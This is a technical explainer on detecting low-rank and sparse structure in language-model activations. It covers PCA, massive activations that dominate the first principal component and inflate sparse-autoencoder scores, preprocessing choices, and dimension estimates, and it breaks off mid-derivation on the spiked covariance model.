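# Finding low-rank structure in neural network activations, and when linear baselines suffice

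## Activations as a table of data, and three meanings of simple structure

A neural network turns each input into a series of long vectors, layer after layer, and computes its output from the last of them. An *activation* is one such vector, made up of the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the input. In a language model of moderate size, it has a few thousand entries. Nobody can interpret thousands of numbers one at a time, so researchers look for a smaller set of underlying variables that accounts for how the numbers change from input to input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention an early example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, to the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed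 a sentence word by word. Researchers have since added many richer methods, and each raises the question of whether it shows anything that PCA or another simple linear method would have missed.

### From text to a matrix

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector of $d$ numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention module adds information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a nonlinear function of the vector at the same position. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

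$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector $h$ is the *residual stream*. Since layers only add to it, $h_\ell$ equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far.

The individual entries of a residual stream vector are not special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out for word vectors that if you multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that come next, the entries change but the model computes exactly the same thing. Finding meaningful variables in the residual stream therefore requires searching for directions. Inside an MLP, the individual entries do matter, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

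To get data for that search, a researcher runs the model over a body of text, records the vector at a chosen layer for each token position, and stacks these vectors as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. Most analyses then subtract the mean of each column.

The number of rows ranges from thousands to billions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 rows at a time, with $d = 4{,}096$. It takes only the last token of each 20-token sequence, because only the last position in these models has access to the whole sequence. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 million vectors of each type, mostly from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, also with $d = 4{,}096$. At two bytes a number, each matrix takes up about 82 gigabytes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs),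 networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary, need even more rows. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses activations from about 500 million English tokens plus text in other languages, shuffled on disk before training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training settings for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, which used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per dictionary for the 2,304-dimensional model Gemma-2-2B.

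Researchers differ in which activation vectors they include as rows. The experiments in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens but dropped the first 200 positions of each, since SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 rows. Wang and colleagues removed vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama models leave out start, end and padding tokens. The Qwen Scope release also filters out very long vectors but doesn't give the exact threshold, so that paper's evaluation had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. "The activations of layer 12" can therefore refer to different data sets, and a handful of extreme rows can change the results of a variance-based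 method.

### Low rank, low intrinsic dimension, sparsity

When someone calls activations "low-dimensional" or "simple", they may mean any of three things.

*Low rank* means that all the rows lie near one flat subspace. Each row satisfies $x \approx \mu + Uz$, where the mean $\mu$ and the $d \times k$ matrix $U$ are the same for every row, and $z$ holds only $k$ numbers. For example, a point on a flat, tilted sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, using the same two directions for every point.

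Activations in real models are low-rank to varying degrees. Wang and colleagues measured effective rank, a count of dimensions that depends on how evenly the data spread over them. It was around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Restoring the top 39.1% of dimensions of the attention output recovered over 99% of the language-modelling performance lost by deleting it. For the residual stream, the same recovery required the top 96.9%. The residual stream as a whole is therefore hardly low-rank, and attention outputs are low-rank only by comparison, since 60% of 4,096 is still about 2,450 dimensions.

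*Low intrinsic dimension* means that a few coordinates describe the data locally, whether or not the surface is flat. If the sheet is rolled into a scroll, two numbers still locate any point on it, but no plane lies close to all of it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which must track how many characters into a line it is to predict line breaks. Averaging the residual stream at each character position and plotting the averages along the top three principal components gives a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, where position along the curve depends on one number, the character count.

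Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, compared the flat and local dimension counts in image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance, while an estimate from distances between neighbouring points gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18.

*Sparsity* means that each row is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and that different rows use different ones:

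$$x \approx \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i \varphi_i, \qquad |S(x)| \le K \ll m,$$

where $m$ is the size of the dictionary. The picture for $K = 1$ is a sea urchin: every point sits on a single spine, yet the spines stick out in all directions and no flat sheet holds them. Baraniuk, Cevher and Wakin, in *Low-Dimensional Models for Dimensionality Reduction and Signal Recovery*, describe the set of $K$-sparse signals as a union of $K$-dimensional subspaces. Because those subspaces cross one another, the set is not a manifold (a smooth curve or surface) in the technical sense.

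Three artificial data sets in 4,096 dimensions show how far apart the properties can come.

| Data | Dimensions with substantial variance | Coordinates needed locally | Directions used per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud on one flat 300-dimensional subspace | 300 | 300 | 300, always the same |
| Closed curve with coordinates $\cos j\theta$, $\sin j\theta$ for $j = 1,\dots,2048$ | 4,096 | 1 | nearly all 4,096 coordinate axes |
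| Sums of 20 directions picked at random from 100,000, with random strengths | 4,096 | 20 | 20, different each time |

If $\theta$ is uniform, every coordinate of the curve has variance ½ and no two coordinates correlate. The data therefore vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any directions, even though a single angle generates every point. In the sparse data set, 20 is the dimension only of the subspace containing a given point. There are more than $10^{81}$ such subspaces, so hardly any two of 10 million rows would share one, and a method based on nearest neighbours would not return 20.

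Low rank guarantees low intrinsic dimension, because a flat $k$-dimensional subspace cannot contain a surface that needs more than $k$ coordinates. Data with low intrinsic dimension can still have high rank. Baraniuk and colleagues add that a manifold's dimension can be far smaller than the number of nonzero coefficients needed to represent its points in any basis.

Something like the second row of the table seems to happen in language models. Cheng and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions of order 10 in five models with $d = 4{,}096$. One of these was Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model whose residual stream had an effective rank of around 90%. The two measurements are not directly comparable, since one used last tokens of short sequences and the other used far more rows, but they do not contradict each other. The gap between linear and nonlinear estimates can also vary within a network.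 In the vision transformers studied in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the two estimates for attention heads agree in early layers and diverge with depth. Such a gap is evidence against a single flat subspace, but by itself it does not distinguish a curved surface from many flat pieces.

These terms get mixed up even in technical work. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) states that attention outputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold and supports this with the low *stable rank* of the query, key and value vectors. Stable rank is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is a linear measure that does not detect curvature, and a low value does not guarantee that the data are close to low-rank. If one direction has a squared singular value of 100 and 4,000 others have 1 each, the stable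 rank is 41, although the top direction accounts for only 2.4% of the sum.

Activations can also have both sparse and curved structure. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an activation as a sum of rarely present features, each of which varies within its own small subspace, possibly along a curve. An SAE can then "tile" the curve with many directions, each active on one stretch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports this for the days of the week, where individual SAE features respond to restricted regions of the shape. With a large enough dictionary, a one-parameter curve can therefore look like a collection of separate sparse features.

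### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Much of this work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis* that a concept corresponds to a direction $\varphi$ in activation space, the projection $\varphi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\varphi$ changes the model's output accordingly. The early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Later studies, reviewed in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), found directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. They find support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one. *The Linear Representation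 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

The hypothesis does not require the directions to be orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout can recover the concept. Suppose "cat" has direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. The readout vector $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", so it recovers "cat" despite the overlap. PCA could not return both original directions, because the directions it returns are orthogonal. When there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of readouts can cancel all the overlaps exactly.

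The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using non-orthogonal directions, and that the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that compress a vector of synthetic features $x$ to $h = Wx$ and rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network keeps only the two most important features when features are usually present, much as PCA would. When features are rare, it stores more than two, in non-orthogonal directions. Without the ReLU, it never stores more than two, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large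 language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can arise without superposition. The near-full rank of the residual stream is also consistent with superposition, but it is equally consistent with many other explanations.

### Four uses, and why a baseline matters

Researchers decompose $X$ for different reasons. Some want to summarize each activation in a few numbers from which they can reconstruct it with little error. Others want a list of candidate concepts to inspect and name, or a two- or three-dimensional map to look at. Some want a direction along which they can change activations while the model runs to change its output, which is known as *steering*.

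Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. PCA gives the smallest squared error of any linear summary of the same rank, yet Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which it did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering. The line-position spiral in Gemma 3 4B looks clearest at layers 18 to 22, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the plot shows little more than a compressed line. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also points out that a steering direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples may pick up incidental differences between them.

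A richer method takes more computation and has more settings to tune. PCA on Gemma-2-2B needs one 2,304 by 2,304 covariance matrix, while the SAEs for the same model were trained on billions of tokens. The richer method is worth using only if its result goes beyond what a *linear baseline* gives. For a summary, the right baseline is PCA at comparable size; for a known concept, it is a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from activations) or the difference between two class means. Barez and colleagues report that probes have beaten SAEs at concept detection, but a probe needs labels and cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label, so this does not settle which is better for exploration.

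Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as VGG-16's last hidden layer and applied their neighbour-distance estimator to both data sets. The estimate for the real activations was low and stable as the sample grew, while the estimate for the Gaussian data was two orders of magnitude larger and kept rising. This kind of comparison can justify a nonlinear method, because PCA depends only on the mean and covariance and so could not have distinguished the two data sets.

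## Principal component analysis and what dominates it

The derivation of PCA is short. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the rows of $X$. The first step is to subtract the mean $\mu$ from every row, and the second is to form the $d \times d$ covariance matrix:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \mu, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_i^\top.$$

The variance of the data along a unit vector $v$ is the average of $(v^\top \tilde{x}_i)^2$, which equals $v^\top C v$. To find the direction with the most variance, maximise $v^\top C v$ subject to $v^\top v = 1$. Setting the derivative of $v^\top C v - \lambda(v^\top v - 1)$ to zero gives

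$$C v = \lambda v.$$

The candidates are therefore the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches without turning. The variance along each one is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, PC2 has the next largest, and so on. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors.

To summarise a row in $k$ numbers, put the first $k$ eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix $V_k$, project, and then reconstruct:

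$$z = V_k^\top (x - \mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + V_k z.$$

PCA minimizes the mean squared error among reconstructions that stay within a flat $k$-dimensional subspace. The best such subspace passes through the mean, and the best approximation to a row is its perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each centred row is the sum of the squared lengths of its captured and missed parts, so minimizing the error means maximizing the captured variance. Any orthonormal directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ capture a variance of $\sum_j \lambda_j p_j$, where $p_j = \sum_i (u_i^\top v_j)^2$ is the share of eigenvector $v_j$ that lies in the chosen subspace. Each $p_j is at most 1 and they add up to $k$, so the captured variance is greatest when $p_j = 1$ for the $k$ largest eigenvalues. PCA chooses this subspace, and its error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

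Take two-dimensional data with covariance

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(1, 1)$ by $C$ gives $(9, 9)$, and multiplying $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. PC1 is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and accounts for 9/10 of the variance. Projecting the centred row $(3, 1)$ onto PC1 gives the coordinate $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, which reconstructs to $(2, 2)$, leaving an error of $(1, -1)$.

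The usual score for a reconstruction is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \mu\|^2}.$$

In the example, one component leaves an FVU of 0.1, which people would report as "90% of variance explained". A reconstruction that always returns the mean has an FVU of 1.

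### Variance is not importance

The derivation doesn't consider how the network uses its activations. Suppose the next layer in the two-dimensional example depends only on the difference between the two entries. Moving along $(1,1)$ doesn't change that difference, so PC1 has 90% of the variance but no effect on the output. Everything the next layer uses lies in the direction with the other 10%. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) notes more generally that PCA assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure, which may not hold. In language models, this problem already appears in the first component.

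### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They called these *massive activations*, using "activation" for a single entry of the vector rather than the whole vector. They loosely defined them as entries with magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short input, the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B at one layer has about 40,000 entries, of which at most four qualify. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

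These entries occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". Ning and colleagues fed each vocabulary item to LLaMA-7B as the first token, and the great majority produced vectors with very large norms, so the effect does not depend on a special start token.

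*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the large values to a few early MLP blocks that act as quadratic amplifiers for one input direction. When a token's vector lines up with that direction, the block's output becomes very large. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the value persists. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw large values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP as the main cause, and finds that the normalisation step before it regulates the scale of these values.

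Sun and colleagues tested what the values do by overwriting them once, at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict text. Setting them to their average over 100 text sequences changed almost nothing. So the model depends on the values, but they carry hardly any information about the input. Their main known role is in attention, where many heads put most of their weight on the tokens that have them (so-called attention sinks). *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way for a head to do almost nothing, since the first token contributes little when attended to.

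### How a few rows take over the variance

Suppose a share $p$ of the rows has the value $M$ along one direction, and all other rows have zero there. The variance along that direction is $p(1-p)M^2$. If the variance in all other directions adds up to $T$, the first direction's share of the total is

$$w_1 = \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + T}.$$

If the constant $M = 3{,}000$ appears in 1% of the rows and $T = 10{,}000$, it accounts for 90% of the variance and becomes the main axis of variation.

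Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for a matrix without centring. Let $M$ now stand for the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ for the summed squared lengths of the others. Then the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first. The proof consists of projecting every row onto the first token's direction. If the first of 128 vectors is 100 times as long as the others, one direction must hold at least 98.7% of the total squared length, even with no alignment at all.

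They also tested the cause directly by deleting the first layer's MLP output in LLaMA3 8B at the first token only. That token's activation vector is normally at least about a hundred times longer than the others, but after the deletion its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs, and the singular values were no longer concentrated in one direction. In models that build up the large values in several stages, such as Pythia 410M, they had to delete every stage to get the same result.

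*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, measures how much of the variance in middle-layer residual stream vectors PC1 explains in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The share ranged from 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). It was above 90% in at least six of the ten models, and for those the common rule of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep only PC1.

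Training creates this dominance. In randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds about 4 to 5% of the variance throughout. In the trained model, its share rises from 5% in the initial token vectors to 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 90% until layer 7 and falls to 6% after the final normalisation. PC1 also dominates in the vision transformer DINOv2-base, where it holds 96% of the variance of image-patch vectors. In a version of that model trained with registers, which are extra tokens that can hold such values, the share is 4%.

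These percentages also depend on passage length. Delisle and Tan used encyclopedia entries of at most 128 tokens for their main measurements, so first tokens made up a fairly large part of the data. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. This roughly matches the formula for $w_1$, in which the ratio $w_1/(1-w_1)$ is nearly proportional to $p$. The ratio falls from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49 as passage length quadruples at each step, about what one would expect if each passage had a fixed number of extreme rows.

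The choice of rows matters even more. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA without the first position, and then without the tokenizer's special tokens as well. PC1 explained the following percentages of the variance for passages of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
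| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, one position accounts for nearly all of the dominance, but in Qwen-2.5-7B leaving that position out makes almost no difference. Based on the two Llama rows, the model seems to put large values at other positions too when its usual start token is missing. Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction without a start token. A method that works for one model or tokenizer setting can therefore fail for another.

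The table also explains why Wang and colleagues found the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B to be spread over about 90% of its dimensions, while here a single direction has 97% of the variance in the same model. They had first removed vectors of extreme length, which would have taken out most of the rows responsible for the 97%.

### What a high score can hide

A dominant PC1 distorts the FVU of any method that reconstructs activations, and the size of the distortion follows from splitting the error in two. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, $P = v_1 v_1^\top$ the projection onto PC1, and $Q = I - P$ the projection onto everything else. The two parts are orthogonal, so

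$$\|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2,$$

and the total variance splits the same way, with share $w_1$ along PC1 and $1 - w_1$ elsewhere. Dividing the error in each part by the variance in that part gives two separate FVUs, and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Here "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside PC1. PC1 is one direction with a huge signal, so most methods reconstruct it almost perfectly. With the first term near zero,

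$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

For GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, is 0.970, and the content FVU of Delisle and Tan's SAEs is 0.141. The total FVU is therefore $0.030 \times 0.141 \approx 0.004$. A report of "99.6% of variance explained" would be accurate but would not show that the SAEs miss 14% of the variance outside PC1.

Qwen-2.5-7B is more extreme. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1, so the error on total variance understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. A baseline of PCA with a single component explains 99.89% of the total variance in the same data, even though it reconstructs nothing outside PC1.

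The approximation held to within 0.2% in all nine models that Delisle and Tan checked, but it requires the method to reconstruct PC1 well. Missing 1% of the variance along PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B adds 0.01 to the total FVU, which is 25 times the SAE's entire error.

### Is anything lost with PC1?

The name "content" implies that PC1 holds none, which is close to true for ordinary classification tasks. Delisle and Tan trained probes on sentiment, news topic and emotion data in eight models. Average accuracy was 79 to 86% with the full activations, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes that had only PC1 scored 38 to 40%, barely above the 35% or so expected from guessing if classes were equally common.

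Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 coordinate with a constant in the running model and measured its next-token prediction loss (in nats, lower is better). The constant was either the overall average or the average at the same position in the text. For comparison, they also replaced the coordinates along PC2 and along random directions with their overall averages. The table gives the original loss and how much each replacement added to it.

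| Model | Original loss | Added: PC1, overall average | Added: PC1, average at position | Added: PC2 | Added: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | +0.80 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | +2.01 | 0.00 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | +5.87 | +1.86 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | +0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

In three of these models, PC1 matters only as a fixed value at each position, which fits the finding that massive activations work as constants. Replacing PC1 with its average at each position still harms Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, presumably because its large values do not always fall in the same places. The PC2 column shows that variance is a poor guide to importance. Removing PC2, the direction with the second most variance, harms GPT-2's predictions, makes no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, and slightly improves Gemma-2-9B's predictions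 on this text.

### Preprocessing choices

Several methods keep a few rows from dominating the result, but each discards some information. Delisle and Tan compared them by training SAEs with 64 coefficients per token on data prepared with each method, then undoing the preparation and measuring the error on all tokens.

| Preparation | GPT-2, total FVU | GPT-2, content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B, total FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU |
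|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 0.0004 | 0.323 |
| Dropping very long rows from training | 3.5 | 77 | 0.32 | 253 |
| Normalising each row | 0.0044 | 0.138 | 0.0006 | 0.474 |
| Whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 0.0010 | 0.196 |
| Removing PC1 and restoring it afterwards | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 0.0002 | 0.202 |

**Centring** is already part of PCA, and it removes only the mean, which the reconstruction adds back. It does little about massive activations. In the earlier example with a share $p$ of extreme rows, the mean square along the spike direction is $pM^2$, and centring subtracts $(pM)^2$, which is a fraction $p$ of it, or 1%. Centring also leaves the ordinary rows $pM = 30$ units from the mean, so anyone who intends to drop the extreme rows should do that before computing the mean. Ning and colleagues skip centring in their plots to keep the origin in place, but a direction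 can then rank first just because all the rows share a large constant component along it.

**Dropping tokens** removes whole rows, so the analysis can't support claims about what the network does at those positions. This is often fine for a plot of ordinary words, which is why Ning and colleagues frequently leave out the first position. A cut-off on vector length is more dependable than a rule about positions. Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of vectors at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base that were more than five times the median length, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result at that layer, but at layer 30 the cut-off of 20 removed nothing and PC1's share remained at 75%.

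A method fitted without the long rows can fail badly when applied to them. The GPT-2 SAE in the table, trained without long rows, has a total FVU of 3.5 on all tokens, while always returning the mean would give 1. On ordinary tokens alone, it did slightly better than the standard SAE (content FVU of 0.134 against 0.136). In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE trained without long rows did worse than the standard one even on ordinary tokens (0.343 against 0.278).

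**Normalising each row** means dividing it by its length, so that only its direction remains and an extreme row counts no more than any other. A decent argument for this is that most transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention module or MLP. But length still affects how far the next layer's addition can turn the vector, and row normalisation discards it unless the researcher stores it separately. Normalisation can also greatly change the score of the same dictionary. For one of OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU in the original units and only 1.03 times after normalisation. Normalising rows before training brought no gain in GPT-2 and gave clearly worse results in Qwen-2.5-7B.

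**Whitening** rescales the data along each principal component to have the same variance:

$$y = (x - \mu)^\top V\,\mathrm{diag}\big((\lambda_i + \epsilon)^{-1/2}\big).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps whitening from greatly amplifying directions with almost no variance. In the two-dimensional example with $\epsilon = 0$, the coordinate along $(1,1)$ shrinks by a factor of 3 and the other is unchanged. Whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank directions, so running PCA on fully whitened data is pointless. Whitening makes sense only as preparation for a different method. It also gives noise in minor directions the same weight as signal in major ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the content error by 39% compared with centring only, but made the total error 2.4 times as large, because undoing the scaling magnifies small errors along PC1.

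**Removing PC1** means subtracting $(v_1^\top \tilde{x})\,v_1$ from every centred row and analysing what is left. If the researcher keeps the removed coordinate, which is one extra number per token, no information is lost and the full activation can go back into the model. PCA on what is left gives the same components as before, starting from the second. Removing PC1 affects SAEs more, because they otherwise divide it among dozens of features that change from one training run to the next. In the table, removing PC1 matches or beats centring alone on every measure with the same total of 64 coefficients, though the gain in GPT-2 is small.

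Discarding PC1 may lose more information than the classification probes suggest. Delisle and Tan also used linear regression to predict a token's position from Llama-3.1-8B activations. The regression explained 95% of the variance in log position with the full activations and 74% without PC1. For how surprising the next token was, the variance explained fell from 55% to 19%. These fits are somewhat erratic, since removing PC1 improved the fit for the model's uncertainty from 62% to 78%. Still, it would be unwise to assume that PC1 is only a nuisance when studying position or predictability.

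## How many dimensions are there: noise thresholds and intrinsic dimension

PCA ranks directions by variance, but the researcher still has to decide how many to keep. Some methods use only the eigenvalues to estimate the dimension of the flat subspace the data fill. Others use the distances between neighbouring points, which can give a much smaller number if the data are curved. A gap between the two estimates is the usual evidence that activations have structure PCA misses, but both estimates can be badly wrong, sometimes for the same reasons.

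### Counts from the eigenvalues

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. When the eigenvalues fall off gradually, the number of components kept depends almost entirely on the share chosen. Suppose 768 eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768. Then 21 components explain half the variance, 373 explain 90%, and 715 explain 99%, with nothing in the data to favour one of these numbers over the others.

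The *participation ratio* needs no cut-off:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $k$. Otherwise it lies between 1 and $d$. In the example with gradually falling eigenvalues, it is about 32 because squaring gives most of the weight to the large eigenvalues.

That weighting makes the ratio very sensitive to a single dominant direction, such as the one that massive activations often create. Take 768 eigenvalues with 97% of the variance in one and the other 3% spread evenly over the rest. The ratio is

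$$\frac{1}{0.97^2 + 767\,(0.03/767)^2} \approx 1.06.$$

Without the dominant direction, the participation ratio is 767. A published value therefore means little unless the authors also say which tokens they included and whether they removed PC1.

Neither count depends on whether removing a direction would change the network's output. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the pseudonymous blogger tailcalled (2024) tried to count directions by their effect on the model. Tailcalled collected Llama3-8B's vectors for one short text at all layers and positions, ranked directions by singular value, and projected every layer's addition to the residual stream onto the top $n$. The text became as probable as in the unmodified model when $n$ reached 1,886 of the 4,096 directions.

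The subspaces for four different texts overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. (Two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $2{,}000^2/4{,}096 \approx 977$ dimensions.) In a larger run with 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction was in the subspaces of about half the texts. This is some evidence against the model relying on one small subspace for all texts. The dimension count is less reliable, because the text had only about 70 tokens. The 32 layers therefore supplied roughly 2,300 vectors, and no method could have found more than about 2,300 directions. tailcalled called it "kind of a null result" from a few days' work, and noted that pooling the layers might have hidden structure specific to each one.

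### Telling signal from sampling noise

In a finite sample, even pure noise has unequal eigenvalues, because some directions vary more than others by chance. *Parallel analysis* estimates this spread by standardising each column of $X$, shuffling the values within each column separately, and recomputing the eigenvalues. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution but destroys the correlations between columns. The researcher repeats the shuffle many times and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank.

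The number of components that pass this test depends on the coordinate system, which is a problem for the residual stream because its individual entries have no special status. The same activations can have hundreds of passing components in one coordinate system and none in another. If we rotate the activations so that the columns are the principal components, the columns are uncorrelated. After standardisation, every real eigenvalue is then exactly 1, while the largest shuffled eigenvalue is above 1 by chance, so no component passes.

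For pure noise, theory gives the answer without shuffling. Suppose all entries of $X$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c = d/n$ be the number of columns per row. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the *Marchenko-Pastur law* puts the eigenvalues of the sample covariance in a band with edges

$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

When $c > 1$, another $d - n$ eigenvalues are zero. With $c = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the band runs from 0.47 to 1.73 although every true eigenvalue is 1, so a sample eigenvalue of 1.6 is not evidence of structure.

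Now give one direction a true variance of $\ell > 1$ and leave the rest at 1. This is the *spiked covariance model*, and it has a sharp threshold. If $\ell$ is below $1 + \sqrt{c}$, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the edge of the band, and in the limit PC1 has nothing to do with the true direction. Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ leaves the band, and the squared cosine between PC1 and the true direction becomes positive:

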